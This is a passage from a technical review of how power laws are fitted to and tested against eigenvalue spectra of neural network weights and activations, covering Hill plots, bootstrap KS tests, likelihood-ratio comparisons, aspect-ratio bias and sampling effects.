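A Hill plot shows this drift. It graphs the Hill estimate α̂ for every possible k, the number of largest values used, against k or the corresponding threshold. At small k the curve jumps around because each estimate uses only a few values. At large k it usually drifts because the calculation includes values from outside the tail. If there is a power law, a flat stretch should appear in between, and its height is the exponent. The log-normal example has no such stretch. Apart from noise, its curve climbs from 1.84 to 2.79 as the threshold rises from 1 to 20.

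Thamm and colleagues used a variant that averages the local slope of the cumulative distribution over 20 neighbouring eigenvalues. A power law with density exponent α appears as a horizontal line at a distance of α − 1 from zero. They found no extended flat region in a 512-by-512 layer of their own network, or in layers from AlexNet and two other networks they trained. The third fully connected layer of VGG19, a close relative of VGG16, had a flat region at about 1 among intermediate eigenvalues, but its largest eigenvalues gave a value of about 2. These values correspond to α of about 2 and 3, and reporting either exponent alone would hide the change in slope.

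Hill plots require the analyst to decide what counts as flat. Clauset and colleagues call the approach subjective and sensitive to noise in the tail. They also mention a shortcut from quantitative finance that uses only the largest √n or n/10 values. For a layer with 512 eigenvalues, this means either 23 values, well short of the rule of 50, or 51, which barely satisfies it.

The range of the data limits every method. Martin and Mahoney quote advice that a power law is meaningful if it holds over at least two to three orders of magnitude on both axes. In the small trained layer from their earlier work, the eigenvalues beyond the random part spanned little more than a factor of two. Over such a short range, a log-normal curve and a power law are almost identical.

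### Fixing the window in advance

Some researchers avoid the search by using the same window every time. The layer-wise training methods that Hu and colleagues build on apply the Hill estimator to a fixed fraction of each layer's eigenvalues. This is fast and removes the jumps between competing minima, but the exponent then depends heavily on the fraction, even for a layer of purely random weights. If such a layer is a large square matrix that follows the Marchenko–Pastur distribution with edges at 0 and 4, half of its eigenvalues lie above 0.65. The Hill estimate from that half is about 2.1, close to the value that HT-SR associates with optimal training. The estimate from the top tenth is about 6.5, which most users would read as under-trained. Yet the layer has learned nothing, and its eigenvalues follow no power law. An exponent computed from a fixed fraction should therefore be compared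 with the exponent of a random matrix of the same shape, computed from the same fraction, rather than with the general thresholds of 2 and 6.

Studies of activations usually fix a range of ranks. Paquette and colleagues used ranks 11 to 200 for networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They started at 11 because the leading eigenvalues of a trained network mostly reflect differences between the ten class averages, which would otherwise dominate the fit. They warn that the slopes depend on the range and that only comparisons within this range are meaningful. For the photographs themselves, the rank exponent was 1.35 over ranks 11 to 200 and 1.29 over ranks 1 to 100. The slope therefore changed slightly with the range, even though the fit over ranks 11 to 200 was almost a perfect straight line (R² = 0.999).

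*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) examines the spectrum of a matrix that measures how strongly small changes in a language model's internal state alter its next-word probabilities. The eigenvalues fall roughly as 1/k over ranks 2 to 80, in models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A comparison of nine further models used ranks 8 to 32 and again found exponents of order one. This narrower window contains only 25 eigenvalues and spans a factor of four in rank, so it is weak evidence for a power law. The exponent is still informative, because it had a correlation of 0.91 with an exponent that Picozzi calculated separately from each model's word probabilities and output weights. The fit describes the spectrum only inside the window and does not justify extrapolating beyond it.

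### Exponent and concentration

A steep spectrum is often taken to mean that a few directions do most of the work in a layer. Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, point out that the exponent is an unreliable guide to this. Moving the endpoints of the fit can change it while the actual concentration of the spectrum barely changes, and two spectra with similar exponents can have quite different leading values. They measure concentration with the participation ratio,

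(Σλ_i)² / Σλ_i²,

which equals the number of eigenvalues if all are the same size and approaches 1 if a single one dominates. It uses the whole spectrum, so there is no tail window to choose.

The participation ratio measures concentration directly and does not depend on where the tail begins. It is 8.1 for the ten eigenvalues from the earlier worked example, which run from 4.0 down to 1.05. Their maximum likelihood exponent is 2.96 with a threshold of 1, but 3.21 if only the top three count as the tail. Nine eigenvalues of 1.05 and one of 106 also give an exponent of 2.96 with a threshold of 1, because the sum of their logarithms is the same, but their participation ratio is only 1.2. For this reason, Shihab and colleagues use the fitted exponent only as a coarse criterion for selecting layers and rely on the participation ratio for their theoretical claims.

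### Does a fixed window make biased exponents comparable?

The usual defence of a fixed window is that a bias shared by every model does not change their ranking. This argument is sound for checkpoints from a single training run, or for networks with the same architecture and inputs. If the slope over ranks 11 to 200 changes between two checkpoints, the eigenvalues at those ranks have changed relative to one another, whether or not they follow a power law.

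The defence fails when the models differ in something that shifts the window relative to the spectrum, most obviously width. In a layer with 1,000 eigenvalues from the table's log-normal distribution, a line joining the expected eigenvalues at ranks 11 and 200 gives a rank exponent of 0.75, equivalent to a density exponent of 2.3. In a layer with 10,000 eigenvalues from the same distribution, the same ranks lie much further out in the tail, and the rank exponent is 0.52, equivalent to a density exponent of 2.9. Using a fixed fraction of the eigenvalues would solve this problem, though the random baseline still depends on the shape of the matrix.

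A fixed numerical threshold is worse because it makes the fitted exponent depend on the scale of the weights. Doubling every weight multiplies the eigenvalues by four without changing the shape of the spectrum. But with x_min held at 7.4, the fitted exponent in the log-normal example would fall from 2.43 to 2.00. Thresholds chosen by rank, fraction or KS distance avoid this because they scale with the eigenvalues.

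The features that justify a window can also move when the number of classes changes. Starting at rank 11 makes sense for ten classes, but with 100 classes the differences between class averages could occupy up to 99 directions. About three quarters of the window, on a logarithmic scale, would then consist of the eigenvalues that starting at rank 11 was meant to exclude.

The bias can vary between layers even when the window, width and inputs are the same. Paquette and colleagues calculated spectra for layers of random weights with a known exponent of 1.31, apart from logarithmic factors. Over ranks 11 to 200, the fitted exponent ranged from 1.06 to 1.17 depending on which of three polynomial activation functions followed the weights, so the bias varied by 0.11. Widening the window would reduce the bias only slowly. For the squared activation, the theoretical spectrum falls with rank k as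 (ln k/k)^1.31. Its local exponent is 1.31 · (1 − 1/ln k), which is 1.12 at rank 1,000 and only 1.22 at rank 1,000,000.

In the same study, the last layers of three trained networks had exponents of 1.40, 1.46 and 1.53. The window alone could produce gaps of this size between networks with different activation functions. One intermediate layer of a trained ResNet-20 had an exponent of 0.33, compared with 1.35 for the photographs, and that difference is too large to be explained by a bias of the size found in the random layers.

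That defence no longer applies if the KS distance chooses a new window for each model. When Mason-Williams and colleagues tracked a small network during training, the average number of eigenvalues in the fitted tail fluctuated but rose overall, from 83 to 138 after one pass through the data and to 172 by the end. A change in α over that period therefore reflects both a change in the spectrum and a change in which part of it was fitted. Refitting all the checkpoints with the same fraction of eigenvalues would separate the two effects, and repeating this with a few other fractions would show whether the order of the models depends on the fraction chosen.

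## Testing whether a spectrum follows a power law

Fitting a power law to any window of eigenvalues gives an exponent, even if those eigenvalues do not follow a power law, so checking whether they do requires a separate test. A goodness-of-fit test checks whether the eigenvalues deviate from the fitted power law by more than chance would explain. A likelihood-ratio test checks whether another distribution fits them better.

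### The bootstrap KS test

The KS distance D measures how far the eigenvalues lie from the fitted curve, but the analyst also needs to know how large D would be if the power law were true. Standard tables for the KS distance assume a distribution chosen in advance. Here the analyst has picked x_min and α̂ to suit the data, which makes D smaller than the tables assume. Clauset and colleagues therefore recommend a simulation, called a bootstrap:

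1. Fit the spectrum and record x_min, α̂ and D.
2. Build an artificial spectrum of the same size. If 20% of the real eigenvalues lie above x_min, draw each artificial value from the fitted power law with a probability of 20%, and otherwise copy a random real eigenvalue from below x_min.
3. Fit the artificial spectrum from scratch, with its own threshold and exponent, and record its D.
4. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of artificial spectra with a larger D than the real one.

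About 2,500 repetitions give a p-value accurate to roughly 0.01.

A small p-value means data drawn from a true power law would rarely fit this badly. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law at 0.1 or below. Many researchers use 0.05 instead, which is more lenient here because the power law is the hypothesis under test.

A large p-value can be weak evidence for a power law. When Clauset and colleagues drew samples of up to about 100 values from a log-normal and an exponential distribution, the average p-value stayed above 0.1, so the test could not distinguish either from a power law. The result also depends on the threshold, x_min. With a known threshold, D exceeds about 0.99/√n in 10% of samples from a true power law, which is 0.044 for 500 tail values and 0.104 for 91. The log-normal distribution in the earlier table has a misfit of 0.084 at x_min = 1, where 500 values remain, and 0.037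 at x_min = 7.4, where 91 remain. For this same distribution, an analyst would almost always reject the power law at the lower threshold and usually accept it at the higher one.

### The likelihood-ratio test

To compare a power law with an alternative, the analyst fits both to the same tail and adds up the logarithm of the ratio of their densities:

R = Σ ln[p_power(x_i)/p_alt(x_i)].

A positive R favours the power law. Studies of weight spectra use four alternatives, where c, β, μ and σ are fitted constants:

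| Alternative | Density above x_min, up to a constant | Shape of the tail |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | e^(−cx) | Not heavy |
| Stretched exponential | x^(β−1) · e^(−c·x^β) | Heavier than exponential if β < 1 |
| Log-normal | (1/x) · exp(−(ln x − μ)²/(2σ²)) | Heavy, but steepens steadily |
| Truncated power law | x^(−α) · e^(−cx) | Power law up to about x = 1/c, then a rapid fall |

R varies by chance, so its sign alone is unreliable. If the n terms of the sum have a standard deviation of τ, then R has a standard deviation of about τ√n. Dividing R by this gives a normalised ratio, and values beyond ±1.96 are significant at the 5% level. In simulations by Clauset and colleagues, classifying moderate-sized samples by sign alone often gave the wrong answer. Requiring significance as well reduced the errors to a few per thousand.

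A significant result shows that one distribution fits better than the other, but both may fit badly. Clauset and colleagues rejected the power law for the sizes of web downloads and the wealth of the richest Americans, even though it fitted both datasets better than the alternatives they tried.

An inconclusive result means the data cannot distinguish between the two distributions. In the same log-normal tail with 91 values, each value adds an average of only 0.011 to the log-normal's advantage, with a standard deviation of about 0.13. The normalised ratio then averages about −0.8, well short of the −1.96 needed for significance, even though the log-normal is the true distribution. The tail would need about 570 values for the average ratio to reach that threshold.

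The comparison also favors the truncated power law, which always fits at least as well as an ordinary power law because it includes the ordinary form as the case c = 0. Clauset and colleagues use a modified test for such cases. By the standard approximation, the extra parameter is significant at the 5% level if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 1.92.

The log-normal and the stretched exponential can also come arbitrarily close to a power law. If μ = −(α − 1)σ², the log-normal's local exponent is α + (ln x)/σ², which approaches α everywhere as σ grows. The stretched exponential's local exponent is 1 − β + cβ·x^β, which approaches α as β shrinks towards zero with cβ held at α − 1. A power law can therefore fit better than either of them only if the fitting software restricts their parameters or stops too early. We learn little about the spectrum from the fact that a power law never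 fits better than the log-normal, and more from how often the log-normal fits significantly better.

The exponential has no such advantage, so it is a useful minimum standard. *Early-stopping for Transformer model training* (2025) applies this standard to the weight matrices in a transformer's attention layers, classifying a matrix as heavy-tailed if the power law fits significantly better than the exponential. One matrix in the first layer passed in every data set and configuration tested. This is evidence of a heavy tail, but a matrix with a log-normal tail could also pass.

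### Eight layers tested in 2022

Thamm and colleagues applied the bootstrap test to eight layers from four image networks, with 2,500 artificial spectra for each and a cutoff of 0.05. They also compared the power law with a truncated power law. They rejected the power law in six of the eight layers.

| Layer | Eigenvalues | Fitted α | KS p-value | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP1024, second layer | 512 | 2.51 | 0.002 | Rejected |
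| miniAlexNet, second convolutional layer | 300 | 2.14 | 0.963 | Not rejected |
| AlexNet, first fully connected layer | 4,096 | 2.29 | 0.0004 | Rejected |
| AlexNet, second | 4,096 | 2.25 | 0.0004 | Rejected |
| AlexNet, third | 1,000 | 3.02 | 0.999 | Not rejected |
| VGG19, first fully connected layer | 4,096 | 2.27 | 0.001 | Rejected |
| VGG19, second | 4,096 | 2.19 | 0.0007 | Rejected |
| VGG19, third | 1,000 | 2.07 | 0.059 | Rejected for the truncated form |

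The third layer of VGG19 narrowly passed the KS test at a threshold of 0.05 and would have failed at the 0.1 that Clauset and colleagues recommend. Thamm and colleagues rejected the power law for this layer because a truncated power law fitted significantly better.

All six rejected layers have exponents between 2.07 and 2.51, close to 2, the ideal value in HT-SR. An exponent near 2 is therefore not evidence that the spectrum follows a power law. Martin and Mahoney had fitted the same exponent, 2.29, to the first of these AlexNet layers and listed a power law as its best fit. That result is compatible with the rejection, because a power law can fit better than the other candidates and still fail the KS test.

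The rejections also depend on the amount of data. All four layers with 4,096 eigenvalues failed. If most of those eigenvalues lay in the tail, a D of about 0.02 would be enough to reject the power law, so the test could detect a departure too small to see on a plot. The two layers that passed have only 300 and 1,000 eigenvalues. But size does not fully explain the results, because the MLP1024 layer failed with 512.

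Thamm and colleagues concluded that the exponent is a "heuristic tool" for describing spectra rather than a genuine property of their tails. They still consider the tails heavy and object only to describing them with a single power law.

### Small networks and large models in 2026

Mason-Williams and colleagues ran likelihood-ratio tests on far more layers. They began with their 100 small six-layer networks, which recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. For each layer, they pooled the eigenvalues from all 100 networks, giving 51,200 values for each of the first five layers and 1,000 for the output layer.

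In all six layers, the log-normal, the truncated power law and the stretched exponential fitted significantly better than the power law. In the first five, the power law fitted better than the exponential, with normalised ratios from 6.8 to 8.2. These tails are therefore heavier than an exponential tail but steepen more than a power-law tail. In the output layer, the exponential also fitted better than the power law, with a ratio of −9.1. The truncated power law had almost the same ratio there, which suggests that its best fit was practically an exponential.

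The results for the large models were much less decisive. Mason-Williams and colleagues tested each layer separately in two image models, ResNet34 and ViT, and three language models, GPT-2, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-1B. In the table, "4–2" means that the power law fitted significantly better in four layers, the alternative fitted significantly better in two, and the test was inconclusive in the rest.

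| Model | Layers | Exponential | Log-normal | Truncated power law | Stretched exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 37 | 4–4 | 0–10 | 0–14 | 1–10 |
| ViT | 50 | 4–2 | 0–7 | 0–9 | 0–7 |
| GPT-2 | 49 | 7–3 | 0–3 | 0–7 | 1–3 |
| GPT-2 Large | 145 | 14–0 | 0–0 | 0–18 | 0–3 |
| Pythia-1B | 64 | 5–0 | 0–0 | 0–2 | 1–0 |

(For ResNet34, Mason-Williams and colleagues print 17 layers favouring the truncated form, but the percentage beside it, 37.838%, implies 14. With 17, the counts would add up to 40 layers in a model that has 37.)

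About 90% of the 1,380 comparisons were inconclusive. The power law never beat the log-normal, and could hardly have done so, since a log-normal can imitate a power law. The log-normal won in 20 of the 345 layers, with 17 wins among the 87 image-model layers and three among the 258 language-model layers. A shortage of eigenvalues does not obviously explain this difference, because GPT-2 Large and Pythia-1B have wide layers, but the search for x_min may have left few eigenvalues in the tails.

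The comparison with the exponential also gives limited support for heavy tails. If the two distributions fitted equally well everywhere, a test with a 5% cutoff would favor each by chance in about nine of the 345 layers. It favored the power law in 34 and the exponential in nine, so some of the tails are probably heavier than exponential. For most individual layers, though, the test is inconclusive.

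Mason-Williams and colleagues say in their main text that the eigenvalues are "typically poorly modelled by power-laws". Their results for small networks support this, but those for large models support only the weaker conclusion in their appendix, that the evidence doesn't single out the power law as the best description. Likelihood ratios also can't show that a power law fits badly in absolute terms. Showing that would take a test like the bootstrap.

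### How far to trust the small-network result

The small-network result depended on pooling. The normalised ratio grows with the square root of the sample size, so a single network would give about a tenth of the pooled value. The pooled ratios against the log-normal in the first five layers run from −3.8 to −6.0, so a single network would give about −0.4 to −0.6, far from significant. The ratio against the exponential would fall below 1, which is also not significant. The mostly inconclusive tests on the large models could therefore have missed departures from a power law of a similar size.

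But pooling can also create a departure from a power law. If every network had a perfect power-law tail but the tails ended at different largest eigenvalues, the pooled density would fall away gradually at the top, much like a truncated power law. Tails starting at different thresholds could make the lower end of the pooled curve too shallow. Differences in the exponent alone would not explain the result, because the networks with the heaviest tails would dominate at large values and flatten the pooled curve instead of steepening it. All 100 networks had the same architecture, data and training method, which should limit these differences but not remove them.

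The tests also assume that the values are independent, but eigenvalues from one network repel each other. Repulsion alone would probably make R vary less than the formula assumes, so the reported p-values would be too large and the rejections would still hold. Other dependence created by training could make R vary more, which would make the p-values too small.

The analyst could deal with both problems by fitting each of the 100 networks separately, computing one log-likelihood ratio for each, and testing whether the average ratio differs from zero. Each network had its own training run, so the 100 ratios would be independent even though the eigenvalues within each network are not.

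### Other spectra that bend

Studies of other matrices have also found that a single power law is too simple. Picozzi compared five curves for the spectra of language models' next-word sensitivity, using the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters. A single power law was preferred in fewer than 7% of the combinations of model and text. Every spectrum had a crossover, with a rank exponent near 1 before it and a median of 1.73 after it. These correspond to density exponents of about 2 among the larger eigenvalues and about 1.6 among the smaller ones, so the density steepens towards large values, as it does in a log-normal.

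*How Many Directions Must a Truncated Diffusion Sampler Retain?* (2026) reports a similar bend in spectra computed from patches of several data sets. A broken power law, with one exponent on each side of a breakpoint, reduced the error on held-out data by a factor of 1.1 to 6.8 compared with a single power law.

Both studies show that part of a curved spectrum can look straight, though neither examined weight spectra. Picozzi's fits over ranks 2 to 80 had an R² of 0.99, but a single power law almost never described the whole spectrum best.

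### Does the exact form matter?

Before Thamm and colleagues published this criticism, Martin and Mahoney had addressed it in their 2021 contest analysis. They describe the precise form of the tail as "less relevant for us" and say they use power-law parameters for simplicity. They treat α as a measure of a spectrum's shape and the KS distance as a separate measure of fit quality.

Some of the test results are also compatible with HT-SR theory. *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (2020) fitted truncated power laws to nearly 10,000 weight matrices and found exponents between 2 and 4 in 70–80% of them. Under HT-SR, one would therefore expect the truncated form to fit better than a plain power law. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025), which proposes a High-Temperature Marchenko–Pastur model of these spectra, counts log-normals as heavy-tailed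 too. By this broad definition, most of the alternatives that beat the power law still support the claim that training produces heavy tails.

The answer is less convincing when a claim depends on which distribution the spectrum follows. Martin and Mahoney argue that the last fully connected layer of VGG16 is clearly not log-normal, because its spectrum leans to the right on a logarithmic scale. This rules out a log-normal for the whole spectrum, but the tail above x_min, which is the part the exponent describes, could still be log-normal.

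In their 2018 paper, Martin and Mahoney used the fitted exponent α to describe the shape of a layer's spectrum and also to try to place the layer in a universality class, a family of random matrices whose spectra share the same large-scale behaviour. This inference is valid only if the spectrum follows the law that defines the class. Thamm and colleagues doubt that trained weights belong to a heavy-tailed class, because few of the spectra they examined had a power-law tail.

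### Parameter or descriptive index

If a power law holds, α is a parameter of the distribution, so every sound estimator should give the same α, apart from noise, on every window inside the tail. The analyst may then also extrapolate, for example to predict the largest eigenvalue of a much wider layer. Clauset and colleagues warn that distributions that look identical over the range of the data can give enormously different predictions beyond it.

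If no power law holds, the fitted exponent still describes the eigenvalues. The maximum likelihood formula implies that

e^(1/(α̂−1)) = the geometric mean of λ/x_min over the tail.

A typical tail eigenvalue is about 2.7 times the threshold when α̂ = 2, 1.4 times when α̂ = 4, and 1.2 times when α̂ = 6. These ratios hold for any list of eigenvalues, so α̂ is a valid measure of how far the tail extends even if the eigenvalues don't follow a power law.

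If a spectrum does not follow a power law, the fitted exponent depends on the procedure used to estimate it, and the usual standard error is no longer justified. In the log-normal example with 91 tail values, the formula (α̂ − 1)/√n gives a standard error of 0.15, but estimates from repeated samples with the same threshold would have a standard deviation of about 0.13.

A fixed cutoff is harder to defend when α is only a descriptive index. HT-SR treats α = 2 as special because of theories about power-law spectra. If the spectrum doesn't follow a power law, α = 2 means only that the geometric mean of the tail eigenvalues is about 2.7 times a threshold chosen by the fitting method. Such a cutoff could still be useful, but researchers would have to establish it from models of known quality, using the same fitting method.

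Mason-Williams and colleagues argue that poor power-law fits undermine the statistical basis of α. They are right about α as a power-law parameter, but it could still be a useful index of quality. Their experiments replacing trained layers with random ones challenge this use more directly, because they test whether α tracks a layer's contribution to performance, whatever the shape of its spectrum.

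## Matrix shape, sample size and error in ranking models

Even as a descriptive index, α is useful for comparing models only if differences in α come from training. Weight matrix shape, the number and kind of inputs, and chance also change fitted exponents, sometimes by more than the gaps between the models being ranked.

### Tall matrices get larger exponents

The Marchenko–Pastur distribution shows how much shape matters. If the weights are random with variance 1, the eigenvalues of a large square layer have a median of about 0.65 and an upper edge at 4, six times higher. For a layer with the proportions of a 512-by-100 matrix, the median is about 0.93 and the upper edge is at 2.08, only 2.2 times higher. The fitted exponent depends on how far the tail extends above the threshold, so the tall layer gets a larger α:

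| Eigenvalues used in the Hill estimate | Square random layer | Random layer shaped 512 by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Top half | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Top tenth | 6.5 | 11.7 |

Neither layer has learned anything, so the whole difference comes from the shape.

Hu and colleagues call this aspect ratio bias and show that it causes practical problems. TempBalance gives larger learning rates to layers with larger exponents, but it normally leaves out the first and last layers and any layer with few eigenvalues. When they included these layers while training VGG19 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, test accuracy fell from 74.19% to 73.22%.

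Their remedy, FARMS (Fixed-Aspect-Ratio Matrix Subsampling), measures every layer through windows of the same shape:

1. Slide a window of fixed proportions, usually a square, across the weight matrix to obtain a set of submatrices, which may overlap.
2. Compute the eigenvalues of WᵀW for each submatrix.
3. Merge the eigenvalues into one list, which amounts to averaging the spectra.
4. Fit α to the merged list with the Hill estimator.

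For convolutional layers, which hold a separate matrix for each position in a small image patch, they merge the eigenvalues across positions, fit a power law to each window separately and average the exponents.

The best evidence that FARMS removes the bias comes from randomly initialised networks, whose layers are all equally untrained and so should have similar exponents. In ResNet-34 and VGG19, the usual method gave some layers much larger exponents than others, and the last layer's exponent rose as the network became wider. With FARMS, the exponents were nearly identical across layers and did not change with width.

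Sampling can also hide what a layer has learned. Suppose training adds one strong direction, spread evenly over a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix of random weights. In a 500-by-500 window, the singular value of that direction shrinks by a factor of about 8, while the largest singular value of the random part shrinks by only the square root of that factor, about 2.9. This makes the learned direction almost three times weaker relative to the noise. A 2,000-by-2,000 window weakens it relative to the noise by a factor of only 1.4. Overlapping windows also repeat much of the same information, so a standard error calculated from the length of the merged list would be too small.

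### Pruning results as evidence for FARMS

Hu and colleagues also tested FARMS by pruning language models, which means setting a share of their weights to zero. AlphaPruning removes more weights from layers with larger exponents, so better estimates of the exponents should lead to a better allocation. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better. The table shows the perplexity of LLaMA-13B with 70% of its weights removed, using three rules for choosing which weights to remove within a layer.

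| Rule within each layer | AlphaPruning | AlphaPruning with FARMS |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 2029.20 | 413.76 |
| Wanda | 14.47 | 14.20 |
| SparseGPT | 13.29 | 13.06 |

The drop in perplexity from 2,029 to 414 is the most striking result but the least useful in practice, because both versions of the model are badly damaged. Even at a perplexity of 414, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 414 tokens. With the two better pruning rules, the improvement is about 2%. FARMS also made a few results worse. With 85% of the weights removed from LLaMA 3.1 8B, for example, it raised perplexity from 3,499 to 3,766 with Wanda and from 401 to 411 with SparseGPT.

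The choice of window adds some uncertainty. For LLaMA-7B at 80% sparsity with SparseGPT, AlphaPruning alone had a perplexity of 96.02. Hu and colleagues tried 16 combinations of window size and number of windows, and got perplexities from 79.42 to 99.23. Their main comparison uses the lowest, so the reported gain of 17.3% is probably somewhat too high. Windows of 500 by 500 gave 88 to 99, on average little better than no sampling, which fits the calculation above.

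The largest windows in this experiment, at 4,096 by 4,096, are the most informative. Since the smallest dimension of any matrix in this model is 4,096, these windows leave square matrices unchanged and only divide the rectangular ones. Perplexity still fell to between 82.6 and 89.6, so correcting for shape probably accounts for much of the gain.

Better pruning doesn't prove that the exponents are more accurate. AlphaPruning uses a rule to turn exponents into pruning ratios, and a change in the exponents may just suit that rule better. A biased exponent could also help if tall layers tolerated more pruning. The untrained networks provide clearer evidence about bias, and the pruning results show that removing the bias is often useful.

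### Too few inputs make a flat spectrum look steep

Activation spectra have a similar problem, but here the relevant ratio is the number of dimensions to the number of inputs. Suppose a layer has 1,000 outputs that are independent and all have a variance of 1. The true covariance matrix then has 1,000 eigenvalues of exactly 1, so the rank exponent s is 0. If the analyst estimates the matrix from n Gaussian samples, its eigenvalues spread out between

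(1 − √(1000/n))² and (1 + √(1000/n))².

With 2,000 samples, the eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix range from about 0.09 to 2.9, even though the true eigenvalues are all equal. The largest come from directions that happened to vary more in this sample, and the smallest from directions that happened to vary less. Sorted by size, they form a falling curve. A line fitted over ranks 11 to 200 gives a rank exponent of about 0.2, and one fitted over ranks 10 to 900 gives about 0.7, although the true exponent is zero.

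The wider window follows the rule in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026), which is to fit from rank 10 to nine tenths of the number of dimensions. This rule requires many more samples than dimensions, as the paper assumes. With 20,000 samples, the eigenvalues would still run from 0.60 to 1.50.

Limited sampling distorts the leading eigenvalues of a steep spectrum less. If the true eigenvalues are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the tenth has a bias of only about 2% with 1,000 dimensions and 2,000 samples, according to a standard first-order approximation. The smallest eigenvalues can still be far too low, so fitting over a window that extends far into the spectrum is risky. In recordings of brain activity, *The dynamics of neural codes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2024) found that the fitted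 exponent stabilised only with more than about 20 samples per neuron, and was typically higher with fewer. By that standard, a layer with 4,096 outputs would need about 82,000 inputs. A language model might need more tokens, because neighbouring tokens resemble each other.

An analyst who can't get more inputs can try to correct the estimate. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) derives an equation that links the eigenvalues of a sample to the decay rate of the full spectrum. The equation can predict the sample's distorted spectrum from a known decay rate, or recover the rate from the distorted spectrum. But the correction assumes that the full spectrum follows a power law, so it can't be used to show that it does.

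### The mouse visual cortex

The comparison between networks and brains relies heavily on one set of recordings, and later analyses have revised its exponent. *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (Stringer et al., 2019) reported that when mice viewed natural images, the variance of the nth principal component of neural responses fell as 1/n. The exact exponent matters because the paper also proved that responses can change smoothly with the image only if the rank exponent exceeds 1 + 2/d, where d is the number of dimensions in which the stimuli vary. For natural images d is very large, so the limit is close to 1, and an exponent just above 1 would make the neural code about as high-dimensional as smoothness permits.

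Neurons respond differently each time an animal sees the same image, and this noise adds to the variance of the responses. Stringer and colleagues used cross-validated PCA, which finds the main directions of the noisy responses and counts only the variance that repeats when the image is shown again. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (Pospisil and Pillow, 2024) identifies two remaining problems. The noise can tilt the directions away from those in which the true signal varies most, and the method can't estimate more eigenvalues than there were images, which numbered only about 2,800 for about 10,000 neurons.

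Their alternative estimates the average eigenvalue, the average squared eigenvalue and the averages of several higher powers, rather than each eigenvalue separately. It uses formulas that are unbiased despite the noise and the small number of images, then fits a spectrum to these averages. In simulations that matched the recordings and had a known exponent, this method recovered the exponent accurately, while the original procedure underestimated it.

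No single power law reproduced the averages from the real data, but a broken power law did much better. Its rank exponent was about 0.5 for the first ten components and about 1.2 for the rest. Across the seven recordings, the exponent of the later part averaged 1.20, compared with 1.01 from the original method. The 2025 journal version also concludes that the spectrum follows a broken power law. If this is right, a network whose exponent is close to 1 does not match the mouse cortex in either part of the spectrum.

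Davidovich and Roudi (2022), in *Bayesian interpolation for power laws in neural data analysis*, examined a different source of error in the same seven recordings. They took the published eigenvalues as given and fitted a power law under three assumptions about the noise around it. The exponent depended on the noise assumption, the range of ranks and the recording, and they could not say whether it was above the limit of 1 for natural images. For stimuli that varied in only eight dimensions, it was clearly above the limit of 1.25 under every assumption. The data could therefore support a claim with a wide margin but not one that depended on a difference of a few hundredths.

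Davidovich and Roudi also question averaging exponents across recordings. Averaging makes sense if the recordings are noisy versions of one law and the noise model is right. The individual estimates for natural images differed by more than expected from their uncertainties, so they doubt that any of their three noise models fits, and perhaps even that there is a power law. These uncertainties also leave out the bias that Pospisil and Pillow found, because that bias was already in the eigenvalues.

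Correcting for noise can introduce new errors. *A critical initialization for biological neural networks* compares two halves of the neurons rather than splitting recordings into training and test periods, because splitting by period inflated the exponent. Artificial networks are easier to measure because most return the same output for the same input. The only remaining error comes from the limited number of inputs, and an analyst can check for it by doubling that number until the exponent stops changing.

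### Exponents that come from the data

With enough inputs, the estimate will be accurate for those inputs, but the exponent may still describe them more than the network. Paquette and colleagues found that untrained layers largely preserve the rank exponent of the CIFAR-10 photographs, 1.35. They also passed the photographs and random Gaussian inputs with the same covariance through a layer of random weights. With the ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero, the two spectra agreed to within a few percent, so the exponent in that layer depended almost entirely on the covariance of the inputs.

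Untrained layers can still shift the exponent somewhat. In fully connected networks with random weights, the spectrum became flatter from layer to layer, and a single random layer with ReLU or tanh activations lowered the fitted exponent by up to 0.26. The last layers of three trained networks had exponents only 0.05 to 0.18 above the value for the photographs, and Paquette and colleagues point out that one untrained layer can shift the exponent by that much. The right baseline is therefore the network's own untrained copy, because an exponent's distance from 1, or from another architecture's exponent, reflects these effects as well as training.

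The mouse recordings show that a system's exponent need not come from its input. Stringer and colleagues also used whitened images, processed to remove the power law from the image spectrum, and the spectrum of the neural responses still fell as 1/n. The same test is easy to run on a network, but a network trained on ordinary photographs may respond unusually to whitened ones, so a change in its exponent would be hard to interpret.

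### How often random layers look well trained

Mason-Williams and colleagues measured how often a weight matrix gets a good exponent by chance. Of their 10,000 random 512-by-512 layers, 16.64% had an α between 2 and 6, the range considered good. Across all the layers, α ranged from 3.5 to 56.6, with a mean of 11.0, a median of 9.0 and a standard deviation of 6.4. The share in the good range was 8% for 768-by-768 layers and 6% for a convolutional layer of ResNet34.

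This makes an α below 6 weak evidence that a layer has been trained. In a network with 24 random 512-by-512 layers, about four would fall in the good range by chance. But Mason-Williams and colleagues tried five common ways of drawing the random weights, and no layer of this size had an exponent below 3.35, so a value of 3 would be strong evidence that the layer isn't random. Whole networks are easier to distinguish from random ones than single layers are, because if the layers are independent, four random ones would all fall in the range less than 0.1% of the time. The 512-by-512 layers of the small trained networks in the same study averaged between 4.1 and 4.2, far below the random median.

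The wide scatter comes largely from the search for x_min. The eigenvalues of a random matrix this large hardly vary from one draw to the next, so fitting a fixed fraction of them would give nearly the same exponent each time. But an automatic search can place the threshold almost anywhere in the spectrum, including very close to the upper edge, where the remaining tail is short and α becomes huge.

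### From error to a ranking

For an analyst ranking models, the size of the error matters only in relation to the differences between them. Suppose the true mean exponents of a collection of models have a variance of σ_b², and each estimate adds an independent error with a variance of σ_e². The reliability of the measure is

reliability = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_e²).

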